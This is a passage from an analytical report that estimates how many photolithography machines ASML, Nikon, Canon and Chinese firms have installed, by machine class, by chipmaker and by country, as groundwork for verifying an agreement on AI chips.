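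### A check against ASML's product families

ASML's 2025 report contains a second set of numbers that owes nothing to yearly sales. In describing its refurbishment work, ASML gives the approximate size of each older family:

| Family | Machines |
|---|---|
| PAS 5500 | 1,800 |
| TWINSCAN XT | 2,000 |
| TWINSCAN NXT:1950 to NXT:1980 (immersion) | 1,000 |
| TWINSCAN AT | 200 |
| **Total** | **5,000** |

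The list leaves out newer NXT models. ASML sold about 1,300 immersion machines between 2011 and 2025, so if nearly all of them were NXTs, about 300 must be newer than the NXT:1980. ASML has also moved some dry ArF and KrF models to the NXT platform. It sold about 820 dry ArF and KrF machines from 2021 to 2025. If between a tenth and a half of them were NXTs, that adds 80 to 410 machines.

The families then total 5,400 to 5,700 machines at the end of 2025. About 215 new machines followed in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to 5,600 to 5,900.

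The family count overlaps with the lower part of the model's range. Either rounding in the family figures or the list's omission of steppers that ASML built before the PAS 5500 could account for a difference of a few hundred. An estimate of 5,900 is at the top of the family count and slightly below the middle of the model's range, and the evidence doesn't justify a more precise figure.

### Which circulating totals hold up

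Two totals for ASML's fleet circulate widely. One, "over 1,000 DUV systems", is true but useless as an estimate of the fleet, because treating it as the total would miss more than four DUV machines out of five. ASML has sold about 1,170 new DUV machines since the start of 2023 alone. The "over 1,000" figure may have begun as a count of immersion machines, or of the 1,000 older NXTs in ASML's family list, and people may later have repeated it without saying so.

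The other total, "more than 6,000" ASML machines in fabs, is probably right if it includes EUV. ASML had more than 5,000 machines in fabs at the end of 2022 and sold 1,101 new lithography systems over the next three years. The fleet would have lost about 60 to 170 machines in that time, so it passed 6,000 around the end of 2025. Adding the central estimates for DUV and EUV in September 2026 gives about 6,260 machines, of which about 360 are EUV. For DUV alone, 6,000 is within the estimated range but slightly above the central estimate.

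Neither total shows how much of the fleet could make advanced chips. According to Hofman, the PAS 5500 does not support 300 mm wafers, the size fabs use for advanced processors and memory. That rules out about 1,800 machines, or 30% of ASML's DUV fleet, and leaves about 4,100.

The old machines are also slow. Hofman gives a top speed of 100 wafers an hour for the upgraded PAS 5500/275, while ASML lists 330 for the NXT:870, a recent KrF model. The newer machine prints 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of the older machine's 200 mm wafers, so it can print about seven times as much silicon in an hour.

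The immersion count is the most important DUV number for an agreement on AI chips. Its margin of error is about 100 machines either way, which is a small percentage of the count but five times as many machines as the margin for EUV.

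## Machines made by Nikon, Canon and Chinese firms

Nikon probably has about 2,800 chipmaking machines in fabs and Canon about 3,000. Their combined total of about 5,800 (plausible range 4,400 to 8,700) is nearly as large as ASML's DUV fleet of about 5,900. Most of the Nikon and Canon machines are KrF or i-line. Only about 180 are ArF immersion, all made by Nikon. Chinese firms have mainly sold machines for packaging, and their immersion and EUV machines are very few or still prototypes.

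### Nikon's sales since 2006

Nikon makes every class of machine except EUV. Its product brochure *Semiconductor Systems* lists resolutions of 38 nm for immersion, 65 nm for dry ArF, 110 nm for KrF and 280 nm for i-line. The first three match ASML's figures for the same classes. Resolution is only part of what a chipmaker needs, but Nikon's immersion machines belong in any count of machines that might print 7 nm-class chips.

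Like ASML, Nikon publishes unit sales by class, and its figures cover most of the past two decades. The table combines Nikon's *Financial Data for the Year ended March 31, 2008* (2008), its later data sheets for 2011, 2013, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2022, and an investor presentation (2026). Each year ends in March, so "2025" runs from April 2024 to March 2025.

| Year to March | ArF immersion | Dry ArF | KrF | i-line | All new | All used |
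|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7 | 33 | 41 | 77 | 158 | 22 |
| 2008 | 15 | 58 | 15 | 58 | 146 | 18 |
| 2009 (forecast) | 25 | 18 | 16 | 51 | 112 | 20 |
| 2010 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 36 | 13 |
| 2011 | 28 | 1 | 12 | 16 | 57 | 25 |
| 2012 | 18 | 3 | 28 | 35 | 55 | 29 |
| 2013 | 13 | 8 | 3 | 16 | 25 | 15 |
| 2014 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 32 | 8 |
| 2015 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 19 | 13 |
| 2016 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
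| 2017 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 15 | 24 | 11 |
| 2018 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 12 | 17 | 13 |
| 2019 | 7 | 11 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| 2020 | 14 | 14 | 3 | 14 | 34 | 11 |
| 2021 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| 2022 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| 2023 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
| 2024 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 23 | 31 | 15 |
| 2025 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 2026 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 22 | 5 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3 | 7 | 2 | 17 | 23 | 6 |

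The class columns count only new machines through 2011 and both new and used machines from 2012. All columns combine steppers and scanners. From 2023 the i-line column also includes "Mini Step & Repeat" systems, a separate line of small exposure machines, so the jump from 16 to 27 that year may partly reflect the new definition. Nikon made the 2009 forecast in May 2008, a few months before the financial crisis, so actual sales were probably lower. The forecast also included two EUV machines, but Nikon never turned its EUV work into a commercial product.

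In the 18 years with actual figures, Nikon sold 747 new machines and 275 used ones. Used machines made up 27% of the total, a much larger share than at ASML. Nikon used to buy back, refurbish and resell its old machines. By about 2022 that supply was shrinking because chipmakers were keeping their machines, so Nikon decided to launch a new i-line model to fill the gap.

### Who buys Nikon's machines

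In the two years to March 2008, Japanese customers took 31% of Nikon's new machines, American customers 20%, Taiwanese 18% and Korean 16%. Later, one "core North American customer" took more than 80% of Nikon's ArF machines, dry and immersion, according to a Nikon transcript quoted by Raaijmakers and van Gerven in *Japan's export restrictions threaten to marginalize Nikon in top litho segment*. They believe the customer is Intel. If they are right, most of Nikon's immersion machines went to one company, which would make them easier to trace than the older classes.

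Nikon tried to reduce this dependence. Nikon's *Precision Equipment Business*, an investor presentation from around 2022, set out a plan to more than double ArF unit sales by the year to March 2026, with at least half going to other customers. ArF sales had averaged about 16 units a year over the three years to March 2022, so the plan implied sales of more than 31. In the target year, Nikon sold three ArF units, none of them immersion scanners.

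Nikon now expects a modest recovery. Nikon (2026) reports specific inquiries from "multiple major semiconductor makers" about its latest immersion machine and a new dry ArF model, and it has shipped the first of the dry machines. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* that Nikon's chief executive, Yasuhiro Ohmura, thinks the company can regain ground in ArF. Even so, Nikon forecasts sales of only three immersion machines in the current year, while ASML probably sold 93 in the first nine months of 2026.

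### Why a year's market share understates the older makers

The most widely quoted market shares for immersion scanners are 98.7% for ASML and 1.3% for Nikon. These 2024 figures come from the research firm TechInsights, via an online database at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses them to justify treating ASML as the only relevant maker.

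The unit figures roughly agree. Nikon sold three immersion machines in the year to March 2025 and ASML sold 129 in calendar 2024, which gives Nikon 2.3% of the two companies' combined unit sales. The gap could be due to the different reporting years or to a calculation based on revenue instead of units.

Nikon's share of annual immersion sales was once much larger than it was in 2024. Nikon sold 18 immersion machines in the year to March 2012 and ASML sold 101 in 2011, which gave Nikon 15% of the two firms' total. Most of those machines are probably still in fabs. The immersion fleet includes about 180 machines from Nikon and 1,550 from ASML, so Nikon's share of the fleet is about 10%, eight times its share of 2024 sales.

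The effect is stronger for older classes. *Stepper production stepping up at Nikon* (2002), an item on the website optics.org about fiscal 1995, reports that Nikon expected to ship around 600 chip steppers that year, 30% more than the year before, which would make about 1,060 over the two years. Nikon has sold only about 880 new ones in the 20 years since April 2006, even counting every machine forecast for 2009 and assuming 22 for 2016.

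### Estimating Nikon's surviving fleet

According to its 2022 presentation, Nikon had shipped more than 9,000 systems, and more than 4,000 were in service at customers' plants. Both figures appear to include machines for making flat-panel displays. Nikon's *Low Risk Solution for 32 nm Process Development*, from about 2008, gives an earlier total of more than 7,800 systems "installed", counting machines for chips, displays and magnetic disk heads together. Nikon's yearly figures imply that it sold about 700 more chip machines and 780 more display machines by March 2022. Adding both to the earlier total gives about 9,300, while adding only the chip machines gives about 8,500, which is too few to match the 2022 total.

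The display machines therefore have to be subtracted from the 4,000. Nikon sold about 900 of them between April 2006 and March 2022, and some older ones must also survive. If 1,200 display machines were in service, that would leave about 2,800 chip machines. Nikon has sold about 100 new chip machines since then, which would roughly offset losses of 1% a year.

The presentation's figures imply that about 44% of Nikon's machines were still in service, whereas ASML reports 95%. Age explains much of the difference. About 85% of the chip machines Nikon had shipped by 2022 dated from before April 2006, and many were steppers for small wafers that fabs have since stopped using. The two companies may also count machines differently, because ASML assumes that a third of the machines it no longer services are still running. The same assumption would add about 1,650 machines to Nikon's total, perhaps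 1,400 of them chip machines. The range for Nikon's chip fleet, 2,400 to 4,200, therefore extends much further above the central estimate than below it.

The split by class is most certain for immersion scanners. Nikon recorded 176 immersion sales, and including the two years missing from the record brings the total to about 210. Some of those were resales of machines already counted, and a few machines have probably been scrapped, which leaves about 180 installed (range 150 to 210).

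For dry ArF, the yearly figures, plus estimates for the missing years, add up to about 220 machines since April 2006. Allowing another 100 for earlier sales and subtracting some losses gives about 300.

That leaves about 2,300 KrF and i-line machines. If they split the way Nikon's recorded sales did, 29% KrF and 71% i-line, about 700 are KrF and 1,600 are i-line. The true split could be quite different, because those sales date from 2006 onward and most of the machines are older.

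### Canon's share of the market and the fleet

Canon sells only KrF and i-line machines for this kind of lithography, so it adds nothing to the immersion count. Its memory-maker customers became much more willing to invest in its machines in early 2026, according to Canon's *1Q 2026 Results* (2026). Unit sales were also rising a year earlier, according to its *1Q 2025 Results* (2025).

Nikon's estimates of the whole market give a rough idea of how many machines Canon sells. Nikon's *Financial Results for the year ended March 31, 2026* (2026) puts world sales of semiconductor lithography machines, which it lists separately from display machines, at 625 in 2024 and 570 in 2025. Subtracting ASML's and Nikon's sales leaves the number sold by Canon and the smaller makers. Nikon does not specify whether its market total includes used machines, so the table shows both possibilities.

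| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World market (Nikon's estimate) | 625 | 570 |
| ASML, all machines | 418 | 327 |
| Nikon, all machines (year to following March) | 28 | 27 |
| **Remainder if the market total includes used machines** | **179** | **216** |
| **Remainder if it covers new machines only** | **227** | **248** |

Canon probably made most of the remainder, which would make it the second-largest maker by units, with up to 40% of the market. Its share of revenue is far smaller because KrF and i-line machines are cheap. Some of the remainder may be packaging machines or machines from Chinese makers.

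This estimate of Canon's surviving fleet relies on assumptions about its past sales. If Canon sold an average of 75 to 150 new machines a year over the past 20 years, and nearly all survive, 1,500 to 3,000 remain from that period. Machines from before 2006 might add 500 to 1,500, for a total of 2,000 to 4,500. A reasonable working figure is 3,000. If Canon's ratio of KrF to i-line machines matches Nikon's, about 900 of these are KrF and 2,100 are i-line. Canon's actual sales history could change all these numbers considerably.

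### Chinese machines in production

SMEE, founded in 2002, was for years China's main lithography company. Its only steady sales have been of i-line machines, most of them for chip packaging. In 2025 it moved its packaging-machine business into a new firm, AMIES, and kept the work on machines for printing transistors and wiring. The fleet totals here exclude packaging machines because they do not increase the number of wafers a fab can print.

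SMEE has sold few machines in more advanced classes. It took in about $50 million from a KrF model in the early 2010s before dropping it for lack of interest, according to AI Futures Project. At ASML's current average price for a KrF machine, that revenue would represent about four machines, or perhaps ten if SMEE charged much less. Its dry ArF model, the SSA600, has had no commercial success since SMEE built a prototype in 2011. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic machine in its fab.

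The position is changing fastest in immersion machines. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a 28 nm-class immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a company with links to Huawei, and that Yuliangsheng aimed to begin mass production in 2027. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two people familiar with the situation, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines.

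The reported output is about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, which is low for "mass production", since ASML sells five immersion machines about every two weeks. Delivery to a fab would also be only a first step. AI Futures Project compares the Yuliangsheng machine to ASML's models of about 2007, and ASML needed another eight years to produce the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm-class chips.

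| Machine | Class | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE and AMIES packaging machines | i-line | In commercial use, outside chip printing |
| SMEE's early KrF model | KrF | A few sold, then discontinued |
| SMEE SSC800/10 | Probably KrF | Government purchase contract, December 2025 |
| SMEE SSA600 | Dry ArF | Prototype in 2011, no commercial success |
| SMEE SSA800 | 28 nm-class DUV | Unconfirmed prototype |
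| Yuliangsheng machine | ArF immersion | On test at SMIC in 2025 |
| Shanghai company's machine | ArF immersion | Manufacture began by July 2026 |
| Government-run EUV project | EUV | One prototype, no working chips |

None of the immersion machines has yet been shown to print chips for sale. Probably fewer than ten are in fabs, too few to affect the world total. That could change within a few years, but forecasts differ widely. Before The Information's report, AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate that Chinese machines would make 7 nm-class chips on a large commercial scale in the mid-2030s. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected fully Chinese-made DUV machines by 2030. The forecasts are partly about different milestones, because a country can build its own immersion machines years before they are reliable enough for 7 nm production.

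China's EUV prototype is further from production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-run project with extensive help from Huawei had built it partly from second-hand ASML components and parts made by Nikon and Canon. It produces some EUV light. AI Futures Project considers it comparable to the demonstration machines ASML shipped from 2006 and estimates, again from ASML's history, that commercial 5 nm production would follow between 2037 and 2044. The project also makes older machines harder to count, because the removal of any it dismantles from the installed fleet doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

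### The weakest counts

The table combines the estimates for the three large makers. The ASML figures are midpoints of the survival model in the previous section.

| Class | ASML | Nikon | Canon | Total | Plausible range | ASML's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArF immersion | 1,550 | 180 | 0 | 1,730 | 1,600–1,880 | 90% |
| Dry ArF | 575 | 300 | 0 | 875 | 750–1,000 | 66% |
| KrF | 2,690 | 700 | 900 | 4,300 | 3,300–5,800 | 63% |
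| i-line | 1,180 | 1,600 | 2,100 | 4,900 | 3,500–7,600 | 24% |

The i-line count is the least certain, followed by KrF. Three quarters of the i-line machines do not appear in ASML's records, and their makers sold many of them before the earliest yearly figures used here. These machines are spread across many small fabs that make sensors, power chips and other simple products. Resales and unrecorded scrapping add to the uncertainty, as they do for ASML's older machines.

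This uncertainty matters less for an agreement on AI chips than its size suggests. Advanced fabs use KrF and i-line machines for coarse layers, but thousands of these machines exist, so a shortage is unlikely to be what limits hidden production. Leaving out Nikon's immersion machines, of which there are about 180, would be a more serious mistake. The margin of error on ASML's immersion count is about 100, so inspectors who relied on ASML's records alone would miss more machines than they allowed for.

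## Which chipmakers and countries hold the EUV machines

TSMC probably has about 190 of the roughly 360 EUV machines in fabs and research sites, and Samsung about 80. Intel, SK hynix and Micron have most of the others. About 185 machines are in Taiwan and 110 in South Korea. No chipmaker publishes a current count, so these estimates are based on a share that TSMC disclosed in 2024, a regulatory filing by SK hynix, and press reports of uneven quality.

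| Holder | Estimate, September 2026 | Plausible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 190 | 165–210 | Its stated share at the end of 2023, plus an estimated share of sales since |
| Samsung | 80 | 40–110 | Remainder after subtracting the other holders; one weak press count of 40 |
| Intel | 40 | 25–50 | Press ranking and a comparison with SK hynix |
| SK hynix | 32 | 25–40 | Press count for 2025, plus part of an order disclosed in 2026 |
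| Micron | 12 | 5–20 | Press ranking below SK hynix |
| Rapidus | 3 | 1–5 | Planned production |
| imec and Albany | 5 | 3–8 | Statements about their research lines |
| **Total** | **362** | | |

The ranges depend on one another. If TSMC has 20 machines more than estimated, the other holders must have about 20 fewer.

### TSMC's share since 2020

In August 2020, TSMC estimated that it had about half of all active EUV machines. It based the estimate on ASML's public statements and its own purchase records (Cutress, 2020, *TSMC*). TSMC later put its share of the installed base at 42% in 2019, 50% in 2020 and 56% in 2023 (Shilov, 2024, *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*). Its number of machines grew tenfold over the same period.

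TSMC's 56% share would be about 124 machines at the end of 2023 if it counted only machines sold since 2017. ASML had sold 221 of those by then, or 241 including earlier ones. An estimate of 124 is consistent with the tenfold growth if the baseline is the start of 2019, when TSMC's 42% share of the 29 machines sold since 2017 would have been 12. The baseline is unlikely to be the end of 2019, because 42% of the 75 machines sold by then is 31, and ten times 31 is more than ASML had sold to all customers by the end of 2023.

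TSMC therefore had about 124 machines at the end of 2023. *TSMC now reportedly operates over half of global EUVs, weighs high-NA adoption* (Liang and Ke, 2024) cites an industry estimate of about 10 machines in 2019, which fits this reading. It also gives figures of 84 machines in 2022 and more than 100 in 2023, which must be running totals because ASML sold only 40 EUV machines worldwide in 2022.

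The evidence after 2023 is thinner. Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* gives TSMC 130 machines in mid-2024 and "likely" around 200 in 2025. The first number is close to the 124 at the end of 2023. The second is the outlet's own guess and looks too high. To get from 124 to 200 by the end of 2025, TSMC would have had to take 76 of the 92 EUV machines ASML sold in those two years, leaving 16 for all other customers.

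The estimate of 190 EUV machines for TSMC assumes that it bought half of the machines sold in 2024 and 2025 and a third of those sold in 2026, when Korean memory makers were buying heavily. Those shares give a total of 187, rounded to 190. If TSMC's share of all sales since 2023 was between 30% and 60%, it has 165 to 210 machines.

On the central estimate, TSMC has 52% of the EUV fleet, so the old claim that it has "about half" is roughly right again. Its share of output may be larger. In 2020 TSMC put its share of all EUV wafers produced to date at about 60% and its share of the machines at 50%.

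### From an order to a count: SK hynix

SK hynix best illustrates the method because it has disclosed the value of a large order. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Doubling EUV Fleet by 2027* (2025), citing the Korean outlet ETNews, gives a starting count of around 20 EUV machines in September 2025, some of them for research. SK hynix planned to add about 20 more by 2027.

In March 2026 SK hynix announced an order for EUV scanners worth €6.9134 billion, as Seok reported for the Korean site DigitalToday. Deliveries run until the end of 2027, and the price includes installation and modification. SK hynix did not disclose the number of machines. *SK Hynix* (Kim, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the purchase in the singular, as "an extreme ultraviolet scanner".

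At ASML's recent average price of €234–238 million, SK hynix's $8 billion order would buy 29 or 30 machines. A Bernstein analyst also estimated about 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix places record $8 billion order for ASML EUV lithography machines*. The true number may be a little lower. If installation and modification take 5–10% of the money, the rest would buy 26 to 28 machines. Dassen also expects the models ASML ships in 2027 to cost more on average, according to 芯东西's *光刻机卖爆！阿斯麦：中国市场很稳，英特尔是No.1* (2026). At €270 million each, the full amount would buy about 26. A fair range for the order is 25 to 30 machines.

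Prices reported in the Korean press are less useful here. TrendForce's *SK hynix Commits $8B to ASML EUV Equipment by 2027* (2026) repeats a range of 300–500 billion won per machine, which would put the order at 24 to 40 machines. But 300 billion won is only €174 million, far below ASML's current average price.

The 2025 plan and the 2026 order probably describe the same expansion, which grew in between. Adding only the order to the original 20 machines gives about 50 by the end of 2027. Adding the plan as well would give almost 70.

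SK hynix's total depends on how many of the machines it ordered have arrived. Tom's Hardware reports that they are for two sites, the M15X fab in Cheongju and a new cluster in Yongin, where the first cleanroom opens in February 2027. M15X has had a cleanroom since October 2025 and opened a second in March 2026. If half the order is for Yongin, M15X can have received no more than about 14 machines so far. If deliveries run at an even pace from March 2026 to the end of 2027, eight will have arrived by September. Adding those eight to the 20 in the press count, and allowing four more for the months between that count and the order, gives SK hynix about 32 machines. It would have about 25 if little of the order has arrived, and nearly 40 if M15X already has its full set.

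### Samsung, Intel and the smaller holders

The only count of Samsung's EUV machines comes from a minor outlet, The Technology Express. Its article *Samsung Lands $7.4B EUV Deal for AI Chip Fab Expansion* puts the total at roughly 40 in 2026, about twice as many as SK hynix.

The count of 40 for Samsung is probably too low. At the end of 2023, firms other than TSMC had about 97 of the machines sold since 2017. If SK hynix had 12 of these, Intel 28, and Micron and the research sites 7, Samsung had about 50. Even if SK hynix had 20 and Intel 40, which are high figures for that date, Samsung would have had about 30, and it has kept buying since. The count of 40 might be a few years old, or it might cover only Samsung's memory lines. The same article's figure of 20 for SK hynix was already at least six months old.

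Samsung's orders are better documented than its fleet. It ordered 15 machines in 2019 for its contract chipmaking business alone, for delivery over three years, according to SemiMedia's *Samsung orders 15 EUV machines from ASML to strengthen its foundry business* (2019). In 2026 it ordered nearly 20 for P5, a new memory fab in Pyeongtaek, a figure also given in Newsquawk's *Samsung Electronics (005930 KS) has reportedly ordered about 70 lithography tools*. Installation at P5 begins in the second quarter of 2027, so the machines ordered for it are not part of the current fleet.

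The best evidence for Intel and Micron is a ranking by ETNews, which placed TSMC first at the end of 2024, followed by Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron. ETNews also reported that adding 20 machines would bring SK hynix level with Intel or ahead of it. SK hynix would then have 40, so Intel probably has 40 or slightly fewer.

Micron adopted EUV late. In 2020 it planned to avoid the technology for several generations of DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Places Massive EUV Tools Order to Boost Capacity* (2020). At the end of 2024 it had fewer machines than SK hynix, so it had at most about 20. The estimate of 12 is the middle of a plausible range.

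Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese company, is preparing to make 2 nm chips at Chitose in Hokkaido. It plans to start in the second half of fiscal 2027 with 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 a year later, according to TrendForce's *ASML’s High-NA EUV for 2027-28* (2026). ASML's rule of thumb in 2018 and 2019 was one machine per EUV layer for every 45,000 wafers a month. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, Rapidus would need three machines at the start and eleven at full output. Current machines are faster, so the real numbers may be lower.

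### Whether the published counts add up

Press figures add up to 200 EUV machines at TSMC, 40 each at Samsung and Intel, and 20 at SK hynix. Another 20 across Micron, Rapidus and the research centres bring the total to 320. ASML had sold 333 by the end of 2025, of which about 315 were probably still installed, so the published counts seem to match the installed fleet closely.

The fit is probably a coincidence, because TSMC's 200 looks about 30 too high for that date and Samsung's 40 about 30 too low, so the errors cancel. If Samsung had only 40 machines today, and the estimates for the smaller holders are right, TSMC would have to hold 230, or 64% of the world's fleet. TSMC has never claimed a share that high, and ASML's sales in 2026 suggest a lower one.

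TSMC and Samsung together have about 270 EUV machines, three quarters of the total. That combined figure is much better known than the split between them, and a current count from either company would settle most of the uncertainty about the other.

Mujtaba's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* reports that EUV made up 66% of ASML's system sales in the first quarter of 2026, and Heise's *Lithography systems* (2026) also gives two thirds. That share implies about 17 EUV machines in the quarter instead of 14, and about 12 fewer immersion machines than the 30 estimated. This correction raises the world EUV fleet from 362 to 365, which is too small a change to affect the allocation.

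### The High NA machines

Ten High NA EUV machines were running at four customers in September 2026, and ASML was shipping or installing another three, according to TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026). The four customers are probably Intel, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC, the chipmakers known to have received a High NA machine.

| Holder | Site | High NA machines | Use |
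|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Hillsboro, Oregon | About 5 | Some layers of processors in volume production |
| Samsung | Hwaseong; others unconfirmed | Up to 3 | Research; DRAM production planned by 2028 |
| SK hynix | Icheon (M16) | 1 | Evaluation for future DRAM |
| TSMC | Probably Taiwan | At least 1 | Research; volume production planned from 2030 |
| imec | Leuven, Belgium | 1 | In qualification |
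| NY Creates | Albany, New York | 1 on order | Research |

The count for Intel is an inference. Samsung received a research machine in March 2025, after Intel and TSMC had received theirs, according to *Samsung takes delivery of first high-NA EUV system* (van Gerven, 2025). TrendForce (2025) reported that Samsung would get two production models by mid-2026. SK hynix installed one in September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Introduces Industry's First Mass-Production 'High NA EUV' Equipment*. If Samsung's two arrived on time and TSMC has only one, Intel has the other five.

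Wafer counts also suggest that Intel is the largest holder of High NA machines. By September 2026, Intel had processed more than a million wafers with them, including tests and research. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* that all High NA machines together had made 1.35 million exposures by mid-July.

Intel uses High NA in volume production only for certain layers of some Panther Lake laptop processors, which it prints in Oregon, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel has also qualified these layers on standard EUV machines, so production of the chips does not depend on High NA.

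The other chipmakers were still evaluating High NA EUV in July 2026, according to Lapedus in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*. They included SK hynix, although it had introduced its machine as a mass-production model. On 8 September, Samsung and ASML (2026) announced that Samsung plans to start using the technology for DRAM in 2028. TSMC (2026) set a date of 2030 the same day. Such plans are often delayed. In 2025 the Korean press reported that Samsung would use High NA for its 2 nm processors, but by September 2026 the reported date for its logic chips was around 2030.

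Two of the three machines in transit are probably for research centres. imec (2026) expects its machine in Leuven to be fully qualified by the fourth quarter of 2026. Albany already offers standard EUV and planned to add High NA in late 2026, according to NY Creates' *Governor Hochul Celebrates Official Opening of Major New R&D Center*.

### From firms to countries

Four of the firms have EUV machines, or are preparing to install them, in more than one country. TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona as well as Taiwan. Intel has EUV fabs in Oregon, Arizona and Leixlip in Ireland. Micron makes DRAM in Taiwan and Japan and develops it in the United States. Samsung is preparing a fab in Taylor, Texas, and ASML was reportedly assembling an EUV team for it in late 2025 (Chen, *Samsung's Taylor fab preparation signals EUV expansion as ASML assembles specialized team*). None of the four publishes how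 its machines are divided between countries, so the table relies on assumptions.

| Location | Estimate | Plausible range | Assumed make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 185 | 155–210 | TSMC 180, Micron 5 |
| South Korea | 109 | 70–140 | Samsung 77, SK hynix 32 |
| United States | 47 | 30–65 | Intel 30, TSMC 10, Samsung 3, Micron 2, Albany 2 |
| Ireland | 10 | 5–15 | Intel |
| Japan | 8 | 3–15 | Micron 5, Rapidus 3 |
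| Belgium | 3 | 2–4 | imec |

The figure for TSMC in Arizona comes from the same rule of thumb as the one for Rapidus. TSMC's 5 nm process has up to 14 EUV layers, so a fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month would need about nine machines. The split of Intel's machines between the United States and Ireland is a guess.

ASML's regional sales offer a partial check on where new machines are going. South Korea accounted for 45% of its system revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 43% in the second, and Taiwan for 23% and 30%. EUV machines made up about 74% of half-year revenue from countries other than China, which cannot buy them. If that share was the same in South Korea and Taiwan, about 17 of the half-year's 33 EUV machines went to South Korea and 11 to Taiwan. South Korea is therefore catching up, and the memory makers' orders for 2027 will continue the trend.

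Which country could control an EUV machine depends on whether control follows ownership or location. American firms own about 52 machines and about 47 are in the United States, but only about 32 are both American-owned and in the United States. Ireland would report Intel's machines in Leixlip under an agreement that required governments to declare the machines on their territory, while the United States would report them under one based on company headquarters. Without a common rule, both governments could count the same machines, or both could leave them out.

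Orders and deliveries also don't always show who holds the machines now. SMIC bought an EUV machine but never received it. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, had two early ones, installed one, and sold both after it gave up on 7 nm chips, according to Cutress.

Firms can use research machines they don't own. ASML opened its High NA lab in Veldhoven to chipmakers waiting for their own machines, so a company could develop a High NA process before it owned a High NA machine (ASML, 2024). The world total excludes the lab's machine, but inspectors would still need to know who uses it.

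## Where DUV machines stand outside China

Outside China, fabs and research sites probably have about 9,300 DUV machines (plausible range 7,000 to 13,000), including i-line machines. About 1,330 of them are ArF immersion machines, and three quarters of those are in South Korea, the United States and Taiwan.

| Region | ArF immersion | Plausible range | Dry ArF, KrF and i-line | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
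| South Korea | 400 | 310–500 | 1,700 | 1,250–2,250 |
| United States | 315 | 240–390 | 1,600 | 1,150–2,200 |
| Taiwan | 305 | 230–400 | 1,650 | 1,200–2,200 |
| Japan | 135 | 90–200 | 1,700 | 1,200–2,900 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 110 | 70–160 | 850 | 550–1,300 |
| Singapore | 65 | 35–100 | 450 | 250–700 |
| **Total** | **1,330** | | **7,950** | |

These country figures are the roughest for any class of machine, except those for China's older machines. ASML publishes its revenue by country but not its machine counts. The estimates use the revenue figures for 2020 to 2025, but most of the DUV fleet was installed before 2020, and the split of those older machines among countries is an assumption.

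### What a share of revenue can buy

ASML reports each country's share of its system sales in euros, not in number of machines. In 2025, South Korea accounted for 25% of these sales, Taiwan for 22%, the United States for 12%, Japan for 5%, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA) for 1%, according to the investment research firm Zacks. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* misreports these percentages as shares of machines, stating that 12% of ASML's tools went to the United States "by unit count".

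Taiwan's 22% came to €5.38 billion. How many machines that would buy depends on their class, because the average prices in ASML's 2025 accounts differ from one class to another.

| Class | Average price, 2025 | Machines €5.38 billion would buy | ASML's worldwide sales, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | €242 million | 22 | 48 |
| ArF immersion | €79 million | 68 | 131 |
| Dry ArF | €27 million | 202 | 16 |
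| KrF | €12.8 million | 419 | 78 |
| i-line | €5.7 million | 946 | 54 |

The last three rows are impossible, because ASML sold far fewer of those machines in the whole world. Taiwan actually bought a mix. China cannot buy EUV machines, so all of ASML's EUV revenue came from other places, where it made up about 71% of system revenue. If Taiwan matched that average, it bought about 16 EUV machines. If it spent the rest on DUV machines in the proportions ASML sold worldwide, it bought about 34 of them, including 16 immersion machines. That makes 50 machines, or 15% of the year's total. Treating the 22% as a share of units would give 72.

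The same calculation limits how many EUV machines Taiwan could have bought. Taiwan accounted for only 11% of system sales in 2024, according to Zacks. Even if it had bought only EUV machines in 2024 and 2025, its spending would have covered about 35. The estimate of 185 EUV machines in Taiwan implies that it received about 36 in those years, which would have left no money for DUV. If EUV machines made up an average share of its spending, it received about 24. Taiwan's EUV fleet is therefore probably nearer 175, with the difference spread over other countries.

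### Six years of sales by country

ASML assigns each sale in its accounts to the country where the customer's fab is, so a machine that Intel buys for Ireland counts under EMEA, not the United States. The figures below, from the annual reports for 2022 and 2025, are in billions of euros and include service and upgrades.

| Region | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
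| Taiwan | 4.7 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 40.9 |
| South Korea | 4.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 37.9 |
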